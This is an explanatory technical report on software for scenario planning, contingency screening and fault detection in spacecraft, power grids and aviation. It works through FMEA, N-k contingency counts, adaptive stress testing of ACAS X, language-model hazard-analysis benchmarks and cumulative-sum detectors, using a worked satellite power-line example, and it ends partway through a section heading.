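# Autonomous software for scenario planning, contingency management and fault detection in complex systems

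## What is being handed to software, and the terms needed

Fault management software watches a machine or network for signs of trouble, works out the cause and helps fix the problem. Spacecraft have carried simple versions for decades, and aircraft, power grids, cloud services and military headquarters now use similar software. Some of it only raises a warning, while some also makes a plan and carries it out, telling a person afterwards or not at all. AI models have begun to take over parts of this work. They have planned drives for a Mars rover, and language-model agents (large language models that read data, call tools and take steps toward a goal by themselves) look for the causes of breakdowns in cloud services. It is still unclear how much of the work software can do reliably and what happens to the people who used to do it.

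### The chain of tasks

A driver on a long trip performs small-scale versions of the tasks being handed to software. Before leaving, she considers the risk of a puncture on the motorway at night and packs a spare wheel. On the road, a dashboard light shows low pressure in one tyre. She has to find out whether the tyre has a nail in it, the air has merely cooled, or the sensor is wrong. If it is a nail, she estimates how far the tyre will last, chooses between the next garage and the hard shoulder, changes the wheel, and phones the people who are expecting her. In engineers' terms, she has imagined failures, detected a problem, diagnosed it, predicted its course, planned, responded and informed others. On a spacecraft or a power grid, informing others may also involve handing control back to a person before the problem is resolved.

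The middle steps of this chain have had a settled order for some time. *System Health Management* (Johnson, Gormley and colleagues, 2011), an aerospace handbook, gives the order as detection, diagnosis, prognosis (predicting failures), choosing a response and carrying it out. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018), a catalogue of what autonomous systems must be able to do, covers the same functions and adds mission planning, along with sharing knowledge and agreeing on tasks with people or other machines.

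A *fault* is a defect or wrong condition in a part, and it may or may not stop the system from doing its job. The nail in the tyre is a fault, and the car may drive perfectly well for the first forty miles. A *failure* means that the system, or a part of it, no longer does its job, as when the tyre is flat and the car has stopped. Much of this software's value comes from what it can do between a fault and the failure that might follow. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* describes a case from Cassini, NASA's probe to Saturn. A month after launch, when the propellant tanks were first pressurised, the main pressure regulator leaked badly enough that engineers had to redesign part of the spacecraft's fault protection. The fault was serious, but the mission did not fail, and Cassini went on to spend thirteen years at Saturn.

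*Telemetry* is the stream of readings, logs and status messages that a system sends about its own condition. The dashboard light is a very small part of it. *Health management* covers detecting faults, finding their causes, predicting failures and deciding what to do about them. A *contingency* is an event outside the normal plan that calls for a response, such as a flat tyre, a lost engine or a lost radio link. A *scenario* is a described course of events that people use to prepare or test a plan, such as a puncture at night in a place with no phone signal. Bajwa advises spacecraft teams to begin with such scenarios, judge how likely and how severe each one is, and turn them into detailed requirements. She adds that many subsystem engineers are certain their own subsystem is perfect, which makes the early conversations hard.

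Working systems are less tidy than this chain suggests. According to *Rethinking System Health Management* (2019), health management and decision making developed largely separately, and even systems with "integrated" in their name have joined them only to a limited extent. The paper argues for merging the two. It even claims that prediction is not meaningful for a system under active control. The tyre example shows why somebody might think so, since the number of miles left depends on how fast the driver goes, which is what she is trying to decide. The paper makes an exception for automated emergency response, which it would keep separate so that engineers can guarantee its performance.

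### Why the work moves to software

Distance is the oldest reason for handing decisions to software. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, and Mars is roughly 55 million to 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a message takes between three and twenty-two minutes to arrive. When a rover signals for help, the answer takes twice that long, plus the time people on Earth need to think.

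Some faults leave no time to consult the operator (the person who supervises the system and can accept, change or override what the software does), even when the operator is close by. Cassini's designers required that no credible single failure should end the mission or badly degrade it, apart from a list of exceptions they were willing to accept. One exception on the list, which Bajwa reproduces, is a power interruption longer than 37 milliseconds. Whatever keeps an interruption shorter than that has to be on board and automatic, because nobody can reach a switch in 37 milliseconds and a signal from Saturn takes more than an hour to reach Earth.

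The number of machines has also outgrown the number of experts. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a satellite's power system is usually looked after. Mission operators work out what the satellite is doing, data analysts run the detection algorithms, senior specialists find the fault, and a response team reads through manuals and old reports to decide on a repair. For an intricate fault, this can take days or months. SpaceX plans about 42,000 satellites for its Starlink network. If one person could look after a hundred of them, the network would still need 420 people on shift at all times.

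Satellites also produce a lot of telemetry. Di and colleagues built a ground copy of one satellite power system, put 17 types of fault into it, and published a dataset with more than 700,000 timestamps. A person looking at one timestamp every second would need eight days and nights to get through it. That is a modest amount of data from a test rig, and a real fleet produces data continuously. Written material also accumulates in design manuals, maintenance logs and technical reports, and Di and colleagues point out that most data-analysis algorithms ignore it. This is one reason for the interest in language models.

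These reasons justify different amounts of independence. Signal delay and speed mean that the software must sometimes act without anyone's approval. The number of satellites and the volume of data only require software to do most of the reading, and a person could still make the final decision.

### Automation and autonomy

People in the field describe such software as having autonomy or automation, but they disagree on where one stops and the other starts. NASA's taxonomy defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control. It distinguishes autonomy from both artificial intelligence and automation, though autonomy often uses both. A set of NASA slides from the same year describes automation as not self-directed, because it needs commands or instructions planned beforehand. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025)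 illustrates the difference with a robotic vacuum cleaner, which vacuums in any case, while its autonomous part replaces the person who would otherwise have told it when and where to vacuum. The paper treats the distinction as a sliding scale from repetitive automation to complete independence.

Thomas O'Neill and colleagues (2022) used a ten-level scale, drawn up by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, to define where autonomy begins. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their classification. Levels 1 to 4, where the computer offers at most options or a single suggestion, count as no autonomy. Levels 5 and 6 count as partial autonomy. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. Levels 7 to 10 count as high autonomy. At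 level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

Two people can apply this threshold to the same machine and get the same answer. But it measures only who makes the final decision. A household circuit breaker cuts the power without anyone's approval, so it would be at level 7 or higher, yet hardly anybody would call it autonomous.

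Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, look instead at how the machine appears to the person who depends on it. They define automation as doing a narrow, well-defined task that a designer has programmed in advance. An autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions and can respond to situations it was not designed for. Yet they argue that all machines are deterministic and algorithmic underneath, so the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". In their example, a fighter pilot trusts the autopilot with his life and thinks of it as part of the plane's controls, like the buttons in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil if asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his human wingman. He can easily check what the autopilot does, but he has to believe that the drone will help when he needs it, so he starts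 to wonder about its goals.

Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this account. Participants worked with software that proposed re-routing an uncrewed aircraft, and they complied twice as often when they could see the reason. Before they could see it, their compliance was correlated with their trust in the software, but afterwards it was not. People seem to fall back on trust when software does not explain its behaviour.

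This is persuasive as psychology but awkward as a way to classify machines, because the same program could be autonomy for a new operator and automation for one who has learned how it behaves. An engineer who has to certify the program needs a classification that doesn't change with the operator.

The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics acknowledges in *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025) that any discussion of autonomy will probably turn into an argument about its definition. It defines an autonomous system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority" with little or no outside control. This wording is probably the most useful for fault management, because people can grant, limit and write down authority. It also separates autonomous systems from decision aids, which may reason at length and recommend a course but leave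 the action to someone else.

Language-model agents have revived the argument, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adds a helpful distinction between autonomy (how far an agent works without its user) and capability (how well it performs on tests). An agent that performs poorly but works unsupervised has high autonomy and low capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accordingly grades agents by what remains for the user to do, using five roles ordered from most to least involved: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

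### Four functions, each with its own setting

A single level of automation for a whole system doesn't show which tasks the software does; it might do all of the watching and none of the deciding. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between functions in the same system.

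In the car, the tyre sensor gathers readings without the driver's help, and the electronics compare them with a limit and switch on the light, so the first two functions are almost fully automatic. The driver decides whether to stop and does the work with the jack. A designer could automate the decision as well, by displaying "stop at the next exit", and leave the action manual, or could make the car pull over by itself.

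Of the tasks in the chain, detection, diagnosis and prediction are mostly analysis, planning is part of decision, and response is action. Imagining failures fits these functions less well, because much of it happens before there is any information to acquire. The ten-level ladder deals almost entirely with decision and action, so it barely covers a system that leaves every decision to a person but selects which readings that person sees.

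Parasuraman and colleagues would choose the settings by looking first at how each one affects the performance of the people involved, then at the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions. They put people first because automation changes the work left to people and can add new coordination work.

SpaceHMchat, which Di and colleagues built for satellite power systems, deliberately automates some tasks more than others. A language model analyzes the telemetry, starts the detection algorithms, names the likely fault and searches the manuals for a remedy, but people keep the authority to act. The designers ruled out a fully autonomous agent on the grounds that space missions demand high reliability and that nobody can transfer responsibility for them to a machine.

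### People and software as a team

A *human-autonomy team* is a group of people and autonomous software that depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020), the data record for the review by O'Neill and colleagues, requires that the software direct itself to some degree, have its own role, and work interdependently with the human members. The review found 76 empirical articles that met its definition. Lyons and colleagues also require the machine to communicate, make its intentions clear, and share with its human partners an understanding of the task and of who does what. Most fault-detection software in service does not meet this standard.

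Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) object in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* that the review by O'Neill and colleagues relies on the levels of automation and so describes the technology better than the team. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose criticism Gao and colleagues report, thinks the word "teammate" is a risk because it may lead people to give up control. He also rejects the idea behind these levels, that more automation must mean less human control, and treats the two as separate dimensions. Anti-lock brakes support his view, since they act by themselves many times a second and give the driver more control of the car.

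### The running example

The rest of the chain uses one small system as an example. A satellite has a regulator, R, a circuit that holds a power line at 28.0 volts as the supply from the solar panels and the demand from the instruments vary. Two sensors, A and B, each measure the line's voltage once a second. Their readings contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 volt. If the noise follows a bell curve, about two in three readings fall between 27.9 and 28.1 volts when the line is at exactly 28.0.

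Trouble in the power system is a realistic example. Di and colleagues cite statistics in which power systems account for up to 44% of satellite anomalies. Later sections return to R, A and B, and each covers only its own task. The first covers what could go wrong with these three simple parts.

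## Working out in advance what could go wrong

An engineer could list most of what might go wrong with R, A and B in an afternoon. The regulator can drift high or low, or cut out. Either sensor can go dead, stick at one value, or constantly read slightly high. The job is easy because the parts list already exists and everyone agrees what each part is for. An oil company that wants to know how the next twenty years could go wrong has no such list. People use the word "scenario" in both cases, but the methods differ, and so does the help software can give.

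### A few futures or many failures

Strategic planners write a handful of contrasting futures and check how their plans would fare in each. The usual example is Shell's work before the 1973 oil shock. In *Scenarios for Trusted Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Pincombe points out that Shell's scenarios prepared the company for a medium-term squeeze on supply, which was enough even though they did not predict an oil embargo. Pincombe calls these preparatory scenarios. Predictive scenarios instead pair each expected situation with its own solution and are brittle, especially against an enemy who changes his behaviour to make the prediction wrong.

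To build preparatory scenarios, planners first choose the critical uncertainties, such as the price of oil or the length of a war. Each uncertainty becomes an axis, and the planners pick points far apart in the resulting space to serve as scenarios. Pincombe and colleagues looked for the axes of future land warfare by surveying 93 military experts anonymously over several rounds. Software can then run a model of the plan at thousands of points and map the region where the plan succeeds. People still choose the axes, and Pincombe lists as an open question whether software could ever find a critical variable that nobody had named.

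Engineers need descriptions of many specific failures, each precise enough to simulate. Software can do most of the listing, simulating and ranking if someone gives it a model of the system.

### From parts to failures and back

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each part, the analyst writes down the ways it can fail and what each would do to the rest of the system. For the satellite's power line, some of the rows might look like this:

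| Part | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| R | Output drifts high | Instruments receive too much voltage |
| R | Output cuts out | Instruments lose power |
| A | Reads 0.5 volt high | Line is healthy, but A and B disagree |
| A | Sticks at 28.0 volts | None, until R drifts and A hides it |

A *fault tree* works in the opposite direction. It starts from one failure, such as "the voltage is too high and neither sensor shows it", and works back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. In this case, R must drift high and A and B must both stick. If each of these faults has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being present in a given month, and they are independent, the chance of all three together is one in a billion. But if A and B share a reference circuit, a single fault in that circuit could make both stick. If that fault has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being present, the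 chance of it occurring together with a drifting regulator is about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than the estimate from a tree that omits the shared circuit.

Engineers can analyse a three-part system by hand, but for a fleet of spacecraft they increasingly generate the analysis from the design itself. NASA Tech Briefs reported in 2015 that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was producing failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) documents from simple design models. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, from August 2026, describes a more ambitious attempt for HelioSwarm, a planned mission in which one hub and eight small satellites will measure turbulence in the solar wind. The company Qualtech Systems described the spacecraft in SysML v2, a standard language for recording a system's parts, connections and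 requirements. Its software translated that design into a model of how failures arise and spread in power, propulsion, attitude control, communications and other subsystems, then generated both the FMEA and the fault trees from the model.

The software also recommended changes to the design, such as where to put sensors. In the power line example, with only sensor A, a drifting regulator and a drifting sensor can produce the same reading. Software that traces every failure to the sensors can find such pairs and suggest adding sensor B. NASA complains that fault management is usually added as a bandage after the design is finished. Generating the analysis early lets engineers act on it while changes are still cheap. However, the demonstration used only early design information, and NASA gives no comparison with an analysis done by hand, so it is unknown how many failures the generated version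 misses.

### Losing one component, or two, or three

In power grids, the list of possible failures becomes too long even for a computer. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation requires operators to keep the grid secure after the loss of any one component. *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment* (2013) uses the rule's usual name, the N-1 criterion, which stands for N components minus one. Cassini's designers set themselves a similar rule for single failures. To check whether a grid meets the N-1 criterion, software removes each component in turn from a model of the grid and calculates where the power would flow instead.

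For a grid with 1,000 components, that means 1,000 simulations. The number of pairs is 1,000 × 999 / 2, and the number of triples is 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6. If one simulation takes a tenth of a second, the times are as follows:

| Components lost together | Cases | Time to simulate them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 100 seconds |
| Two | 499,500 | 14 hours |
| Three | about 166 million | 192 days |

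Quadruples would take about 131 years. Even pairs would take 14 hours, which is too long for an operator because demand and generation will have changed well before the run ends.

Simultaneous outages of two components matter because, although any given pair is unlikely to fail, a large grid has many possible pairs. *Anticipating contingengies in power grids using fast neural net screening* (2018) assumes for simplicity that every single outage has the same probability and that the probability of a double outage is the square of that. If each of 1,000 components has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in some period, any given pair has a one-in-a-million chance. But there are 499,500 pairs, so the operator should expect an average of one single outage and about 0.5 double outages in that period. The real figure for double outages is probably higher, since a storm can take out neighbouring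 lines together, and in the North American blackout of 2003 lines went out one after another.

Software therefore has to choose which cases to simulate. The common method is to give every case a quick, approximate score, sort the list, and run full simulations from the top until time runs out. *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) describes the full check as a severity index, which can combine overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits, and cases where the calculation finds no workable state. In ten minutes, an operator could run 6,000 of these checks, covering 1.2% of the pairs. If the quick score ranks a dangerous pair below the first 6,000, that pair goes unexamined. The paper's main criticism of heuristic rankings is that they cannot rule this out.

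Another approach discards only the cases that it can show to be safe. When a line goes out, its power shifts to other lines in proportions that engineers can calculate beforehand. A neighbouring line might take on a fifth of it, for example. *Fast Algorithm for N-2 Contingency Problem* (2012) puts upper bounds on these shifts for many pairs of line failures at once. If every line would stay within its limit even at those bounds, the software can drop the pairs without simulating them. The 2013 paper reports that two rounds of this certified 99.9% of all pairs as safe on a model of the Polish grid. A grid with 3,000 lines has about 4.5 million pairs, so at a tenth of a second each, simulation time would fall from five days to under eight minutes. These safety guarantees depend on a simplified model that treats power flow as linear and leaves out voltages.

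Neural networks are now used for part of this work. *PhyPro-FM* (2026) traces a move from simple networks to ones that take the grid's layout as an input, since every outage changes that layout. Microsoft (GridSFM) and IBM (GENCO) have each built a large pre-trained model for such problems. A trained network is fast, but a low score is only a prediction that a case is harmless, so it seems safer to use the network to choose which cases to simulate first than to rule cases out permanently.

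### Searching for the likeliest accident

The possible encounters between two aircraft on a collision course are harder to list than pairs of outages, because the aircraft can turn, climb or descend differently every second, and the order matters. With only ten choices at each of 50 steps, there would be 10^50 possible encounters.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for likely accidents using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the program controls everything in the simulator that is normally left to chance, and is rewarded for causing an accident by the most probable route. Probability matters because an accident is nearly always possible, and knowing that an oncoming driver could swerve into the car's lane at the last moment does not help engineers design a better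 car.

The reward has three parts. At each step, the program receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, which is a larger penalty for less likely disturbances. If the simulation ends in an accident, the program receives a bonus. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, which guides the search by scoring near misses better than wide ones. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. In base-10 logarithms, one manoeuvre with a 1 in 1,000 chance has a penalty of 3 points, while two manoeuvres with 1 in 100 chances have a total penalty of 4, so the first route scores higher if both lead to an accident.

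Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb or descend, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The agency supplied ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state the researchers could not see, so they let the search choose only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the program could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led to it, then try new ones from there. It built a tree of these moments, returning most often to branches that had scored well but still sampling those it had tried less.

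A near-collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found one in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Ordinary random simulation of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. The starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the program searched for ways to cause it, so these percentages are not accident rates. A search that found no near-collision did not prove the encounter safe.

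The details of the accidents were more useful than the number found. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the order to climb and the pilot's response, so the pilot began climbing from underneath the other aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some cases with three aircraft, each received conflicting messages from the other two. ACAS X then told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real weaknesses.

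Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the program for making one fail while the other succeeded. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it is designed to alert later to avoid bothering pilots unnecessarily, which leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

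### Scenarios written by language models

All of these methods need a model of the system that a computer can run. Many safety analyses begin earlier, with engineers discussing a written description of the system, and language models seem suited to this work. In an early test, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse automatic emergency braking and a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to work without people, but thought that with careful design it might outperform experts.

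*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports a study by Xu in which ChatGPT identified failure modes that human analysts had missed. This shows that a model can add to an existing list, but not how much it would miss if it wrote the list itself. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) came closer to measuring such omissions, although the task was writing diagnostic reports. The language model covered 34% of the causal chains in an FMEA of aero-engine faults when unaided, and 71% when given the FMEA.

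*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine language models on 1,000 of the 3,000 real hazard analyses it collects from the car industry. All the analyses concern one malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it should not, in different traffic, weather and road conditions. Each model first describes what could happen and who is at risk. It then rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could avoid the harm. A table in ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, converts the three ratings into a risk class. The lowest class needs no special safety measures, and the classes above it rise from A to D.

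Certified engineers produced the reference answers for the ratings. Another language model scored each written description from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the engineers' version. Wu and colleagues checked this scoring on 180 outputs and found that the model's scores correlated with engineers' scores at about 0.8 to 0.95.

Most of the models scored above 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, for naming the people at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.20. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible hazard descriptions. That seems generous given the second score, though the test may be partly at fault. In one example, the engineers' description puts the car on a downhill road, but the scenario printed beside it does not mention a slope.

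The models also did poorly at assigning risk classes. They were scored by macro-F1, which combines how many of a class's cases the model found with how often it was right when it named that class. The score is averaged over the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The best result, from GPT-5.5, was 0.261 out of a possible 1. A simple program with a few hand-written rules scored 0.171, which was higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first increased the most dangerous error, rating class A to C cases as needing no special measures, from 14.9% to 41.0% of those cases. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores may already be out of date.

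Other errors overstated the risk. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 kilometres an hour. The engineers thought the driver could probably avoid a collision and chose class B. The model rated the situation nearly uncontrollable, which alone moved the case to class D.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, give the language model less freedom. Their tool follows the STPA method, which looks for unsafe commands and interactions between parts that are all working as designed. Ordinary software lists every command in the system description and creates a blank entry for each of the four ways a command can be unsafe. For a command that disconnects the satellite's instruments, these would be failing to send it when the voltage is too high, sending it when the line is healthy, sending it too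 late, and ending the disconnection too soon. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one. It can still leave a command out of the system description at the start.

With this tool, models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. These lists are hard to compare. The tool's first version reported total disagreement between two models because they had used different names for the same controller. Matching entries by shared words helped, and matching them by meaning raised measured agreement by another 43 to 61 percentage points. Any figure for agreement between two models therefore needs to include the matching method.

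*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) splits the writing of a US Army training exercise among several copies of GPT-4o. It sorts the tasks by how much a person should do. Software can write standard text alone, an expert should check predicted troop positions, and people should make the creative choices with the model suggesting options. The paper shows the generated orders next to an expert's version but doesn't score them. The generated orders read fluently but never mention crossing a river or similar water obstacle, which is part of the main attack in the expert's version.

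### Failures that the model cannot express

Software can only generate scenarios that its model can describe, and more computing time does not remove this limit. The three-part table for the power line has no row for an error in the program that reads the sensors. None of the 166 million triple outages on the grid includes operators' screens showing old data. In the ACAS X tests, the sensors had no noise and the pilots obeyed every order after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found an accident that began with a wrong altitude reading or a pilot ignoring an order.

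Strategic scenarios have the same weakness. Pincombe's example is HMS Glorious, a British aircraft carrier that German warships sank off Norway in June 1940. The British had ignored radio traffic analysis that pointed to German ships at sea, and the carrier had no air patrol up and no lookout in the crow's nest. Pincombe thinks the largest danger comes from critical variables that planners have not identified, and suggests that software might look for them by subjecting the plans it tests to shocks.

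Engineers can also widen the model by studying what has gone wrong in the past. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) reviews reports of 445 dives by Sentry, a robot submarine that surveys the deep sea. Of these dives, 192 (43%) departed from the plan in some way, but only 24 (5.4%) ended early. The paper classifies each event by its cause (hardware, software, environment or human error), its effect on the mission, and the conditions under which it occurred. These conditions include whether the problem was constant or intermittent and which state of the robot or its surroundings it coincided with.

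On one dive, a methane sensor mounted on Sentry's recovery hook created so much uneven drag that the robot could not hold a straight course above 0.6 metres a second. No part had broken, so an FMEA that went through the parts one at a time would probably have missed the problem. In the new scheme, the entry would link the sensor's position, the speed and the wandering course, and planning software could use it to keep the robot slower on the next dive.

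Two language models first sorted the reports. They agreed fully on 68% of the 387 classifications that Thierauf and Scheutz compared, and the researchers settled the rest by hand. Timing and causation were hard to judge from written reports. Thierauf and Scheutz found that no one cause accounted for most of the failures, but they don't give the share for each cause. Their scheme also assigns every event only one of four causes, while Lee and colleagues found that near-collisions rarely had a single cause.

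Thierauf and Scheutz's taxonomy also has no category for attackers. An earlier taxonomy they review separates deliberate disturbances from accidental ones, but theirs drops the distinction. If somebody fed false readings into sensor A, an analyst using their taxonomy would have to file the attack under hardware, software, environment or human error. If the analyst chose hardware, the obvious remedy would be to replace the sensor, and the attacker could go on feeding false readings into the new one.

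## Detecting that something is wrong

Suppose regulator R develops a fault and the power line falls from 28.0 to 27.8 volts. The instruments have not failed yet, so this is a good time to detect the fault. But the drop is only twice the standard deviation of the noise, so even a healthy line produces a reading of 27.8 volts or lower about once every 44 seconds. A detector has to notice the drop quickly without raising too many *false alarms*, which declare a fault when none exists.

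### Fixed limits

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single reading goes above an upper limit or below a lower one. According to *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024), spacecraft control rooms typically have software that does this, and some that matches readings to known patterns of trouble. Engineers usually find subtler problems by eye, which is expensive and error-prone.

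For the power line, a natural choice is to set the limits three standard deviations either side of 28.0 volts, at 27.7 and 28.3. If the noise follows a bell curve, 0.27% of healthy readings fall outside these limits. Sensor A reads once a second, or 86,400 times a day, so it alone would raise about 233 false alarms a day. But the detector catches a drop to 27.8 volts quickly, after six seconds on average, because about 16% of readings then fall below 27.7.

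Wider limits get rid of the false alarms but make the detector very slow. Setting the lower limit at about 27.4 volts would produce only one false low-voltage alarm in 80 years, but the drop to 27.8 volts would then go unnoticed for an average of 17 hours. Wide limits still work well for large failures. If R cuts out completely, the next reading is far below any limit an engineer would choose. However, no limit catches a sensor that has stuck at 28.0 volts.

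### Adding up small deviations

A limit check throws away each reading as soon as it has passed. A *cumulative sum* keeps a running total, so that many slightly low readings in a row count as evidence even if none of them would raise an alarm alone. After each reading, the software updates the total S:

S = max(0, S + deviation − k)

Here the deviation is how far the reading is below 28.0 volts, and k is an allowance of 0.1 volt, half the drop the engineers want to catch. The alarm sounds when S reaches 1.0 volt. If S is at zero and the next three readings are 27.75, 27.90 and 27.70, the deviations are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.30. Each deviation, minus the allowance, is added to S, which goes to 0.15, stays there, and then rises to 0.35.

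While the line is healthy, the average deviation is zero and the allowance lowers S by 0.1 volt a second. The max(0, ...) stops S from going negative, so a long healthy period cannot delay a later alarm. After the drop to 27.8 volts, S rises by an average of 0.1 volt a second and should reach 1.0 in about ten seconds.

Siegmund's approximation gives a more exact figure for the average number of readings before an alarm:

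L ≈ (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / 2d²

In this formula, d is the average change in S per reading, before the floor at zero is applied, in standard deviations of the noise. The alarm level in the same units is 10, and b is that level plus 1.166, a correction for S jumping past the level. After the drop, d is 1 and L is about 11 seconds, five seconds longer than the three-standard-deviation limit takes. On a healthy line, d is −1 and L is about 2.5 billion seconds, or one false alarm in about 80 years.

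This version detects only drops. Detecting rises takes a second sum for each sensor, so watching both sensors in both directions takes four. Together, the four sums would give a false alarm only about once every 20 years.

The 80-year figure assumes that each reading's noise is independent of the last, follows a bell curve and has a standard deviation of 0.1 volt, and that the healthy line averages exactly 28.0 volts. If sensor A reads only 0.05 volt low, the same formula gives a false alarm every 39 hours. If the noise is really 0.2 volt, it gives one about every 16 minutes. Correlated noise has a similar effect. If 60% of each reading's error carries over into the next, the total over many readings varies as much as it would with independent noise twice as large. If radiation corrupts a single reading to 26.8 volts, S passes 1.0 at once.

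Real telemetry breaks all of these assumptions. Kotowski and colleagues list varying sampling rates, gaps when the radio link is down, slow trends as parts age, and shifts between operating modes. Engineers can measure the noise in orbit and set the alarm level accordingly. For the sensor that reads 0.05 volt low, raising the alarm level from 1.0 to 2.0 volts restores the rate of about one false alarm per century and delays detection of the drop by only ten seconds. The change is worthwhile because the delay grows in proportion to the alarm level, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

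### Comparing readings with a model

The deviation from 28.0 volts is a simple example of a *residual*, the difference between what a sensor reads and what a model of the healthy system predicts. The model for a regulated line is a single number, but most other readings need a more detailed model. A healthy solar panel produces almost no voltage in the Earth's shadow, so a fixed lower limit has to allow readings of zero and can't detect a panel that fails in full sunlight. A model that accounts for whether the satellite is in sunlight would predict a high voltage there, and the failed panel would produce a large residual.

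The model therefore needs the right operating mode. In SpaceHMchat, the assistant for satellite power systems that Di and colleagues built, a language model determines the mode by following a decision tree written by engineers. If the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt, the first step records that the satellite is in sunlight. If the load currents are above 0.5 ampere, a later step records that an instrument is running. The language model reached the right conclusion every time in their tests. But the first step alone would classify a satellite in sunlight with a dead panel as being in shadow, so a detector that relied on it would need another source of data, such as the satellite's position, to detect the fault.

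Two sensors on the same line, A and B, should give nearly equal readings, so their difference can serve as a residual without a model of the regulator. If B starts reading 0.5 volt high, this residual shifts by 3.5 times its noise. But if R drifts, A and B move together and their difference stays close to zero. Engineers therefore compute several residuals and use the pattern of which ones react to help find the faulty part. A sensor stuck at 28.0 volts needs a different check, because it agrees almost perfectly with the model. Its readings have no noise, so the software can raise an alarm when several consecutive readings are identical.

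Residuals are reliable only if the model used to compute them is accurate. If engineers forget to model the slight voltage drop a heater causes, every use of the heater looks like a fault. Anyone who knows the model can also feed in false readings that keep the residuals small.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be right nearly all the time and still produce mostly false alarms. Imagine an operator who checks a fleet of satellites in one-hour windows, and suppose that one window in 10,000 contains a fault. The detector catches 99% of the faults and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the healthy windows. Over a million windows, the numbers come out like this:

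| | Windows | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a fault | 100 | 99 |
| Healthy | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, about one in a hundred. Most are false because there are so many healthy windows that 1% of them far outnumbers all the faults, not because the detector is badly made. Catching the last 1% of faults would barely change the result, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half the alarms real.

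One way to reduce false alarms is to require two detectors to agree. If the detectors for sensors A and B each raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy windows, and those false alarms are independent, both do so in only 0.01%. The shared reference circuit that invalidated the fault tree calculation would invalidate this one too, because a disturbance in that circuit would trigger both detectors at once. Requiring agreement also means that a fault in only one sensor raises no alarm.

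Adding sensors makes false alarms more frequent when any one sensor can raise the alarm. With 58 independent channels, each with a 1% false-alarm rate per window, 44% of healthy windows would contain at least one false alarm.

### Learning what normal looks like

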